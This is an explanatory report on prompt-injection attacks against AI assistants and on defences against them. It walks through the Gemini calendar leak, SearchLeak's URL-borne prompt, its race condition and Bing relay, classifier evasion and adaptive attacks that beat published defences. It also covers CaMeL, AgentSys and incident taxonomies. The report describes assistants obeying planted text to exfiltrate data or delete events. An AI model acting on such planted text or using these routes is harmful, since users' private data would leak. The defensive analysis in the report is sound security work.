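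None of the safeguards that EchoLeak had to get past would have helped here, because Gemini's answer contained no link or image and the browser didn't contact an outside server. An investigator reading a log of tool calls would see a calendar assistant creating a calendar event. To find the leak, they would have to read the event's description and check who else could open it.

Miggo says the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", but doesn't say which ones. The most likely case is an organisation where colleagues can see the details of each other's events unless an event is marked private. A colleague there can't read the private meetings, but the new event isn't private, so the colleague can read in its description what the privacy setting was supposed to hide. This would explain why Miggo describes the flaw as a way round Google Calendar's privacy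 controls.

A stranger with no access to the calendar would gain nothing from the new event. They would need another step, such as getting Gemini to add them as a guest, and Miggo's attack didn't include one. The danger therefore comes mainly from colleagues and from business partners who share calendars. Their invitations are also more likely to pass Google's setting for known senders.

Miggo's result also means that a calendar assistant can fail the trifecta test even if it can't send messages or open web pages. If other people can read the calendar, the assistant can send information out by creating an event. An assistant that passed the test could therefore fail it after someone changes the calendar's sharing settings, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed.

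According to Miggo, Google was already using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts when the attack worked. The planted text resembled an ordinary user request for a summary and a new calendar entry. No phrase in it was suspicious by itself, and the harm came from who had written the invitation and where the summary went.

Google confirmed the flaw and had fixed it by the time Miggo published its report. Miggo's example uses the date Saturday 19 July, which matches the 2025 calendar, so Miggo probably ran the test about six months before publishing. The test is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini would have behaved in January 2026.

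### SearchLeak: the same exit a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824). The attack ends much as EchoLeak did, with a Microsoft service passing stolen text to the attacker, but it starts differently and needs one click.

Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a search phrase in its web address. Copilot treated the phrase as instructions as well as a search query, so an attacker could put a prompt in the address and send the link to an employee by email or chat. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the prompt with the employee's access. Tools that block phishing links were of little use because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

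The attacker's text reaches Copilot as the user's own request rather than in a retrieved document, so this isn't indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. Training a model to distrust retrieved content therefore gives no protection, and even a model that never confused a tool's output with its user's words could follow the prompt. The error occurs before the model processes the prompt, when the software treats any text in the address as the user's own.

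The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard against dangerous formatting was to wrap the text so that the browser would show it as plain characters, but Copilot added the wrapping only after it had finished the answer. Until then, the page showed the answer as it was being written, and the browser fetched the image as soon as it appeared. The wrapping turned the image into harmless text a second or two later, but the browser had already sent the title in its request for the image. This is a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two steps happens first.

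The page's content security policy still limited where images could come from, so this time the attack used Microsoft's Bing as a relay. Bing can search the web for pictures similar to one at a given address. Its server fetched the attacker's address to examine the supposed picture, and the request included the email's title.

Bing was already on the list of allowed image sources that Ravia published in 2025. After EchoLeak, Microsoft apparently didn't remove every domain that could relay a request. Teams fetches outside material and Bing analyses pictures. Both features are useful on their own, and the people who built them had no particular reason to think about Copilot. Someone reviewing the list would have to work out what each service can be made to fetch, which is a much bigger job than checking that Microsoft owns it.

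As Varonis says, the chain it built needed all three weaknesses, but the last two didn't depend on how the prompt arrived. If a planted email had got past Microsoft's classifier, as EchoLeak's did, the image and the Bing relay might have worked without a click.

SearchLeak could also reach more data than EchoLeak. The EchoLeak email could extract only what the employee's question had already brought into the context window, whereas the SearchLeak prompt started its own search. Varonis says that it could therefore reach anything the employee could, including calendar entries and company files. The published example takes only the title of one email, but this can be valuable if the title contains a login code. An attacker who already had the victim's password for another service could trigger such a code and then use SearchLeak to collect it. The victim would have to click in the short time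 before the code expired, so the attacker would need some luck or a persuasive message.

Microsoft's entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis published the details. It confirms that the user had to do something for an attack to work, and states that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to act and that there was no known exploitation. Varonis calls the theft silent, although it acknowledges that the victim may see Copilot "thinking" and then an odd answer. Someone who clicked on a link and saw Copilot search their mail might well become suspicious, but the data would already have been taken.

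### Who can see the data

Reports about these attacks often say that an assistant "leaked" something. The word can describe three quite different situations.

| Where the data is | Who can read it | What would show this | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's own session | The user, who was already entitled to it | The answer on the user's screen | An EchoLeak link that nobody has clicked |
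| In a place another account can open | Anyone with access to that place | Opening it from the other account | The calendar event in Miggo's attack |
| On a server or account the attacker controls | The attacker | The data itself in the attacker's log or inbox | The email title in SearchLeak |

In the first situation, an attack may have partly succeeded without exposing anything, because the model has put a secret into its answer but only the user can see it. A screenshot of that answer shows that the model followed the attacker's planted text, but not that data got out, since a filter could still remove the link or the browser could block the image. In the EchoLeak research, the content security policy stopped the first version of the image attack. The answer can still expose the secret later if the user shares the conversation or presents their screen in a meeting.

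Once the data is in a place that another account can open, it counts as exposed even if nobody has looked. A company that found one of Miggo's events on an employee's calendar would know from the sharing settings who could have read the summary. Without a record of who had opened the event, it couldn't rule out that one of them had read it. Deleting the event would only prevent further reading.

Confirmed receipt requires evidence from the attacker's end or something equally direct. Researchers have this evidence because they run the server that stands in for the attacker's. Varonis, for example, prints the request that such a server would log, with a security code in the address. This shows that the channel works from start to finish, but not that a criminal has received anyone's data, since the researchers acted as both victim and attacker.

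A company investigating a suspected theft has only its own records to work from, and the relays in EchoLeak and SearchLeak make the theft harder to find there. The employee's browser contacts only Teams or Bing, so a list of the domains it visited would look normal. The attacker's server is named only inside the full address, and many companies don't keep full addresses for traffic to services they trust. Even a suspicious address shows only that the browser asked the relay to pass the data on. Any request that reached the attacker would have come from Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft is better placed than its customers to find out whether the data arrived.

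## Defences and what they leave exposed

Planted text does harm only if the software retrieves it, the model follows it, and a tool or browser carries out the resulting action. A defence can stop the attack at any of these steps. Defences that examine the text have to tell a hostile email from an ordinary one, and attackers can reword the hostile email until it passes. Defences that examine the action don't depend on the wording, but they also block some of the things users want an agent to do.

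### Controlling what the agent retrieves

One defence is to keep untrusted text from reaching the agent. For an agent that writes and runs code inside a company, Meta suggests filtering by "author-lineage". The software tracks who wrote each piece of data and drops anything from an untrusted author, and people review what it dropped by mistake. Google Calendar's known-senders setting is a similar restriction. It fails if the attacker is a colleague, as in the most likely version of Miggo's attack, or has taken over a friend's account. Such restrictions also make an agent less useful, since a sales assistant that ignores strangers will ignore new customers.

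A provenance label records where a piece of text came from. The software attaches the label to the text and keeps the two together, so an agent can save an outsider's claim to memory and still identify its source months later. But some part of the software has to act on the label. If the label only appears next to the text in the prompt, it may have little effect on the model, as Ye and colleagues found with role tags.

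A company can also keep outside text in a separate store. EchoLeak's email reached Copilot because Copilot also searched the employee's mailbox when answering questions about company business. With separate stores, it would answer a question about parental leave by searching only the personnel documents, which outsiders can't easily write to. But to check whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract, Copilot would need both stores, and any hostile text it retrieved would end up in the same context window as the private file.

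Checking permissions at retrieval limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to use their existing access system to restrict each search to what the user may see, and to filter the results before they reach the model. This stops an attacker from using one employee's agent to read another's files. It would not have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, which took only data that the employee was entitled to read.

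### Training, markers and classifiers

Once hostile text is in the context window, the model has to ignore it. Developers train models to do this with examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. StruQ and SecAlign are two published methods that use this approach. Other methods change the prompt instead of the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text so that it stands out, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Classifiers block text that looks like a planted instruction, but EchoLeak's email got past one.

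Wen and colleagues compared several of these defences on AgentDojo's standard attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Spotlighting | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 14.7% | 63.2% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 6.8% | 40.6% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.9% | 43.3% |

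The classifiers stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer of its ordinary tasks. Presumably they often blocked harmless text, since business mail is full of instructions. PIGuard's very good 0.9% was measured on a fixed list of attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, measures how well defences work against attackers who adapt to them. It criticises earlier work for testing defences on old attacks, or on automated attacks that weren't adjusted to the defence being tested. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

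For each of 12 published defences, the researchers chose the kind of attack most likely to beat it. Three of the four kinds were automated, and worked by trying a text, scoring the result and revising the text. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences protect only against jailbreaks. The table shows results for most of the others.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
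|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Second run with the user's request replaced | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompt defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. The researchers say that combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem either, but they give no figures for this.

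These attackers had advantages that the sender of a hostile email usually lacks. The automated search against the classifiers, for example, received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn whether the message arrived, but can often buy the same product and practise on it first. The rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve with preparation, and are little guide to the share of ordinary attacks that would succeed. The researchers still recommend classifiers as a "useful—but limited" way of stopping unsophisticated attacks.

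Training an agent on more examples of attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. In that work, only training that kept generating new attacks made models robust. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may be mostly repeats of one attack.

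Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign with the pages that present a leak as a routine step. The model trained with SecAlign leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the same base model without the training. The difference could be due to chance, but SecAlign clearly didn't prevent the leaks. It blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed every time, so the researchers had set it up correctly. SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, and its protection didn't extend to an agent with tools.

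A model does much better when its only task is to inspect the page. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret, and it flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones. They call this an upper bound because their question described the attack they were looking for. They also gave GPT-4o a stricter confidentiality rule that listed forbidden uses of the secret and ended with a ban on sending it "in any form". Leaks fell from 31.9% to zero, but the protection depended on those last three words. When they removed them and kept the list, leaks rose to 48.8%.

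### What a confirmation prompt has to show

A confirmation prompt blocks a tool call until the user approves it. If the software enforces this, the attacker has to deceive the user as well as the model.

However, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes users who see so many approval requests that they say yes to all of them. This approval fatigue affects careful people too. Willison's example of a lapse in attention is Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request a year is hostile, the user sees about 7,300 requests a year and should approve all but one. Few people would still be reading them by the time the hostile one appeared.

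A useful confirmation prompt shows the details that distinguish a legitimate action from an attack. "Send this email?" looks the same in both cases. The user needs to see the recipient's full address, where that address came from, and the email's text and attachments. "Send the sales report to an address found in an invitation from outside your company" gives the user a reason to stop. A prompt to delete an event should show which event it is and whether the user asked for the deletion or the assistant proposed it after reading something.

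The software should generate the approval prompt from the tool call itself, because a model that has followed planted text may also describe the action misleadingly. The approval should cover only the action on the screen. A reply in the conversation isn't enough, because in the delayed invocation attack the boiler turned on after an ordinary thank-you. In SafeBreach's later attack on Gemini, the user did receive a request for permission but thought they were agreeing to something else. A separate button beside the details of the action would make both tricks harder.

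Asking people for approval less often makes each request more noticeable. Under guidance from AWS and SANS, reported by Help Net Security, a person reviews every high-impact action, however confident the system is, while low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. The rule for high-impact actions matters more, because a model that has mistaken an attacker's request for the user's may be very confident. Meta admits that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background with nobody watching, and hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise them.

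### Limiting permissions and destinations

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An assistant that answers questions about the calendar doesn't need a delete tool, and without one it can't delete events. But agents often use the user's own login, which gives them access to everything the user can access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

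A policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each tool call against written rules, can make that decision. Under "default-deny", it refuses any call that no rule allows. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this the most critical design pattern for securing agents and write, "The model is never the control". They also advise companies to keep backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that an attacker who got the agent to delete a server would cause an interruption but not a permanent loss.

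Chat windows can close the image channel by refusing to load pictures from other sites. This works however the attacker phrases the planted text, and users lose only some pictures. But attackers can still send data out through exempted sites, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak did by using Microsoft services as relays.

An outbound allowlist applies the same idea to all requests and lets the agent contact only approved addresses. In Rahman and Kim's tests, no secret could leave under an allowlist, because the software checked the destination regardless of the content. They compared this with a guard that searched outgoing requests for the secret. When planted text included an instruction to disguise the secret first, the agent leaked it in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it. An improved guard could undo several disguises and stopped every leak that used them, but it missed another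 disguise in every trial because the researchers hadn't written it to recognise that one.

An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests to unlisted sites, so it suits an agent that deals with five known services much better than one that searches the web. As a compromise for a travel assistant, Meta suggests letting the agent open addresses returned by a trusted source, but not addresses it has put together itself. The agent can still read a hotel's page but can't send out private data by adding it to the end of an address.

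Neither version would have stopped Miggo's attack, which wrote details of private meetings into a calendar event without contacting an outside server. They wouldn't prevent a deletion either. To protect the calendar, the software has to track whether the user or a stranger's text caused each change.

### CaMeL and one calendar request

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent between two models. The privileged model can use tools but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. The privileged model can have the quarantined model summarise an email and the software display the summary to the user, without receiving the summary itself.

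Planted text can still change the values that the quarantined model returns. If the user wants to send a document to an address in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's instead. The privileged model would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, prevents this by tracking where each value came from.

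Suppose a user asks, "Send the sales report to the client contact listed in tomorrow's meeting." The privileged model receives only this sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program line by line.

| Line of the program | What the interpreter does | What it records about the result |
|---|---|---|
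| Get tomorrow's events | Calls the calendar tool | Came from the calendar, where outsiders can write |
| Find the contact's address | Gives the event text to the quarantined model, which must return an email address | Depends on the calendar text, so untrusted |
| Get the sales report | Calls the file tool | Came from the user's files, and only certain people may read it |
| Send the report to the address | Checks the policy, then calls the email tool if the policy allows it | |

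If an attacker has put text in the event description telling the assistant to delete next week's meetings, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no delete tool. The program contains no line that deletes anything, and the privileged model has already written it and never reads the description. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only the paths in a plan made from trusted information.

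If the planted text instead supplies the attacker's address, the second line returns that address and the program continues. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy written as ordinary code receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. In the program's last line, the recipient's address depends on text that an outsider could have written, and that recipient isn't on the list of people who may read the report. The interpreter can refuse to send the report or ask the user, and it has the facts that a good confirmation prompt needs.

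This label check would be useless in an ordinary agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, notes that a policy requiring a trusted recipient would always fail there. The agent's one model reads everything in a single context window, so any address it writes might depend on a stranger's text. CaMeL can distinguish trusted values from untrusted ones because its interpreter keeps each value in its own variable.

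### What CaMeL costs and where its guarantee stops

In Wen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded against CaMeL. But the agent completed only 30.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without a defence, and used 6.09 million tokens instead of 0.82 million. Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival system and used a small model from 2024, which may have been poor at writing the programs CaMeL needs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss of usefulness generally shrank as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. The 30.0% is therefore probably a poor guide to how CaMeL would perform with a current model.

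The loss also depends on the task. Rahman and Kim built a simplified version in which the planner never saw the web page and the model that read the page never held the secret. It produced a good summary in nine of ten clean runs, but the plan in that test didn't depend on the page's contents. A request such as "read the client's email and do whatever it asks" gives the privileged model almost nothing to plan from. It also requires the agent to follow instructions in the email, which CaMeL forbids.

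The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain policies as a limitation, along with the burden on users who have to approve exceptions. Willison says he finds such policies hard even after two decades in application security. Each policy also checks one tool call at a time, so CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule that covers several calls, such as "whenever you cancel a meeting, tell everyone who was invited". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program against such rules before it starts, and sends it back for repair if one of its paths breaks a rule.

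The guarantee also holds only if everything the privileged model reads is trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) points out that the planner in some agents can read descriptions written by an attacker, for example when a user connects a hostile tool. CaMeL's planner would also have accepted the prompt in SearchLeak, because the software presented it as the user's own request. Only the checks on where data may go could then have stopped the theft.

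Splitting work among several agents can break CaMeL's guarantee even if each agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a coordinator passed work between them. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator correctly handled the summary as untrusted data until it put the text into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and also emailed the summary to an outside address.

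The researchers call this boundary laundering. They had switched off the data policies, but a policy might not have helped, because the messaging agent had received the address as part of a trusted request. They fixed the problem by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. An attacker who knows about the handover can target it, so the 0.2% may understate the weakness.

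SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, which cites research from April 2026, reports that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern by the time of publication. Most of the evidence for strict separation therefore comes from test environments.

### AgentSys and the Rule of Two

AgentSys, proposed by Wen and colleagues, gives up part of CaMeL's guarantee so that the agent can change its plan during a task. Before the main agent calls a tool, it states which information it wants back, such as the title and start time of each event. The software gives the tool's full output to a temporary worker agent, which extracts that information. The main agent reads the short result and decides what to do next.

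Workers can also call tools. If a call might change something, another model first judges whether it fits the user's request. That model receives the request and a list of earlier calls, but never the outside text, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. If it rejects the call, the software has anything that looks like an instruction removed from the text, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

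| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% | 48.3% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 52.9% | 3.25 million |

These are Wen and colleagues' own figures, again with GPT-4o-mini. They also tested AgentSys with parts removed. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with only the temporary workers and 8.6% with only the checking and cleaning, so most of the protection comes from keeping the raw text out of the main context window. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure raised the full system's attack success rate from 0.8% to 2.1%, and to 6.9% in the banking tasks. These rates are still low, but the attacker was weaker than the range of methods in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

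Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry an attacker's words to the main agent. This is a serious gap for a calendar, because any assistant that reads out the day's meetings has to ask for the event titles, and Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in a title. The worker might drop the suspicious part, but the software checks only that the worker's answer is in a valid data format. In CaMeL, the privileged model would never see the title.

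Meta's Agents Rule of Two requires supervision for any agent that has all three of the properties it lists, but it doesn't track individual values. Meta's examples of compliant agents include a browsing assistant that can visit any site but starts without the user's logins, and a coding agent that can change company systems but reads only trusted sources. An agent may also change modes partway through. For example, it can browse first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate outward before it opens private files.

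The rule is easy to apply and needs no special interpreter, but Meta gives no attack success rates for agents that follow it. It's also much less precise than CaMeL. For a calendar assistant that reads strangers' invitations, the rule requires supervision even when the user says, "Delete my two o'clock meeting." CaMeL could allow that deletion, because the instruction and the time both came from the user, and require approval only for changes that depend on someone else's text. Meta accepts "another reliable means of validation" in place of human approval, and CaMeL's label checks might well qualify. The user would then see fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

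### Errors that strict separation allows

CaMeL restricts which actions outside text can cause and where private data can go, but it can't ensure that the text is true. If a user asks for a summary of the week, the program gets the events, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. Planted text in one event could make that model leave out a job interview or falsely report that a meeting has moved. No policy would block this, since the user is entitled to read a summary of their own calendar. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) quotes Rehberger as saying that once a system includes untrusted data in a model's input, "the untrusted data influences the output".

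A false value can also get into a field that the plan allows outsiders to fill. Suppose the user says, "Pay the invoice that came this morning." The program has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and the interpreter can check that each is a number but not that it's the right one. A policy could refuse to pay any account number taken from an email, but then the assistant can't pay a new supplier. If the policy asks the user to confirm the number instead, the user has to recognise a wrong one, which is hard without an earlier invoice to compare it with.

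Outside text can also affect which of the user's permitted actions an agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data may determine which branch of CaMeL's plan runs, although it can't add a new branch. If the user says, "If the client has cancelled, cancel my train too," a forged message saying the client has cancelled will lead the agent to cancel the train. The agent has followed the user's instructions exactly. A human assistant who believed the message would do the same, and in both cases the remedy is to check with the client.

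### Better models or firmer limits

People who work on these defences disagree about how much they can rely on the model. A security blog post about Meta's rule in November 2025 criticised some people at Anthropic and OpenAI for still saying that prompt injection could be fixed. A more moderate view is that better models and filters will make the risk small enough to accept, as spam filters did for email. The newest models' low attack success rates and ChatGPT's resistance to Rahman and Kim's pages give this view some support. Strict limits can also make agents useless, which attack success rates don't measure. According to SC Media, companies have abandoned trials of agents for this reason.

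Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. Nobody would accept a protection against SQL injection that failed 1% of the time. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. It says general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, and it recommends building narrower ones.

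Much of the disagreement is over how a model's remaining failures are distributed. Whether a hostile message succeeds depends heavily on its wording, as Rahman and Kim showed with paraphrases. An attacker who finds a wording that always works can send it to every user of that model, and the average success rate over all the wordings people have tried is then a poor guide to the losses. If each message instead had an independent 0.2% chance of success, a million of them would succeed about 2,000 times, and a company could estimate the losses and insure against them.

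Better models would help under either approach. A stronger planner makes CaMeL less restrictive, and a quarantined model that resists planted text returns fewer false values. How far to rely on the model depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. If an assistant only suggests meeting times, a good model and a classifier are probably enough, because the user sees each suggestion and a bad one does little harm. The case for limits outside the model is much stronger for an assistant that pays invoices, because one malicious message could make it send money that the user never gets back.

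## Classifying a case by entry route, weakness and effect

Before a company can choose among these defences, it has to know what went wrong in its own case, and the usual labels give only part of the answer. "Prompt injection" describes the cause but not what the victim lost. It fits both EchoLeak, which sent private text to an outside server, and the calendar invitation that opened a flat's windows without leaking anything. "Data leak" describes the effect but not what to repair, since it fits both EchoLeak and an employee who pastes a password into a chatbot with no attacker involved.

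Chu makes a related complaint about research surveys, which usually sort threats by type of attack. The label "adversarial inputs", for example, covers both an input that an attacker has altered mathematically to mislead the model and a poisoned document that corrupts an agent's memory. Developers would deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages memory, so they can't tell from the label where to put a defence. Chu instead classifies attacks by the component they target and by how long they take to show an effect: within one model call, within a session or across sessions. A fourth class covers attacks that don't depend on any session, such as those hidden in training data.

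### A record with eight fields

A more useful record keeps the cause and the effect in separate fields.

| Field | Question | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Who planted the text | Who wrote it, and what access did they have? | A stranger, a colleague, nobody |
| Carrier | What did the text arrive in? | An email, an event title, a wiki page |
| Retrieval route | What brought it into the context window? | A search by meaning, a request for today's events, saved memory |
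| Weakness | What should have stopped the attack and didn't? | The model obeyed an email, a filter missed a link |
| Permission used | Whose access did the agent use, and to what? | The user's mailbox, the user's home devices |
| Effect on data | What did someone read, change or lose? | Text sent to an outside server, a false answer |
| Outside action | What did the agent change outside the conversation? | A deleted event, a sent message |
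| Persistence | What remains after the conversation ends? | A false memory, an email still in the mailbox |

The weakness field often needs several entries, because a product may have failed to stop the attack at several points. Permission has its own field because agents usually do damage with access that somebody gave them on purpose. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), by a researcher at the application security vendor, attributes most real failures to authorisation and to how software connects a system's parts. A team that recorded only the model's mistake would miss both causes.

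Fields shouldn't be left blank, because later readers can't tell what a blank means. "None" should mean that somebody looked and found nothing, and "not established" should mean that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### What the catalogues classify

Security teams also tag cases with identifiers from public catalogues so that others can search for and count them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists risks. MITRE, a US research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses in products. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI as AI 100-2.

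| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Closest entry for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A risk to an application built on a model | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk from an agent that can act | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| CWE | A flaw in a product | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting |
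| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack | NISTAML.018, Prompt Injection |

According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's LLM list is for a model that serves as one component of an application, and its agentic list is for a model that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and trigger further events. Many real cases fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises people to read both lists.

### OWASP's changing numbers

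The current LLM list is the 2026 edition, dated 3 August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives its order, and The Cyber Panel (2025) reproduces the previous one. Eight of the ten risks changed number between the two editions. Some numbers have now had three meanings:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
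| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |

The 2023 column comes from Reddy and Gujral, whose table for EchoLeak uses the 2023 numbers even though their introduction cites the 2025 list. They tag the step in which Copilot retrieves the attacker's email as LLM08, which meant excessive agency in 2023. In the current list, LLM08 is hidden context exposure, which appears to have replaced the 2025 entry on leaked system prompts. Including the year in the tag, as in LLM03:2026, prevents readers from looking it up in the wrong list.

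The numbers are also ranks, but a high rank doesn't mean that a risk causes the most recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incident counts alone. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition, but still put prompt injection first. It says that fewer clean examples reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. Labelling may also lower the count, since a database might file an injection that leaked customer records under "information disclosure".

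Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, usually because an agent has too many functions, too much permission or too much autonomy. The category closely matches the permission field and applies whether or not an attacker planted anything.

Giskard (2025) reproduces the agentic list, which runs from ASI01 to ASI10. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, as malicious content changing an agent's objectives or decisions. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers an agent misusing a legitimate tool because of a poisoned input, an ambiguous prompt or excessive privilege, so this tag alone doesn't show that there was an attacker. ASI06 covers poisoned memory and context, and ASI08 covers failures that cascade from one part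 of a system to others. Since the list includes both causes and consequences, one case can carry several tags.

### ATLAS: what the attacker did

ATLAS divides prompt injection (AML.T0051) into direct, indirect and triggered forms. A triggered injection is set off by a user's action or a system event, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries. The invitation that made Gemini wait for the user's thanks was both indirect and triggered.

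MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* has its own identifier, AML.T0070, and covers planted false information, malicious instructions and fake search entries. The tag therefore doesn't show whether the model followed an instruction or repeated a false statement, and these call for different defences.

Each ATLAS technique also belongs to a tactic, which is the attacker's purpose at that point. PromptRiskDB lists RAG poisoning under Persistence, with the theft of private Slack messages as an example, and prompt injection under Execution. The Slack attack needs both tags because the attacker left text where a search would find it and got the model to follow it. Zenity Labs worked with MITRE to add more techniques, including one for finding out which sources a RAG system searches. An attacker who does this has used a catalogued technique even if the rest of the attack fails.

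### CWE and NIST: the flaw and the type of attack

CWE entries describe the product's flaw. MITRE's CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. MITRE allows this identifier to be used for real vulnerabilities, which isn't true of every CWE entry. The entry's wording implies that a developer could have built the prompt safely, which the NCSC disputes, so the tag is more useful for identifying the flaw than for finding a remedy.

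A related MITRE entry, CWE-1426, covers products that don't adequately check whether a model's output complies with their security, content or privacy policies. Copilot's failure to remove a link in an unusual format fits this entry. Microsoft could fix that failure without making the model any better at resisting planted text.

The weakness tag CWE-1427 groups cases loosely, covering flaws that expose different kinds of data. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities under it. The newest, from November 2026, let logged-in users of OpsTree REMS make its chat assistant reveal the developer's hidden instructions. An older one in GitLab, a platform for software projects, let an attacker extract the contents of a customer's private issue, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*.

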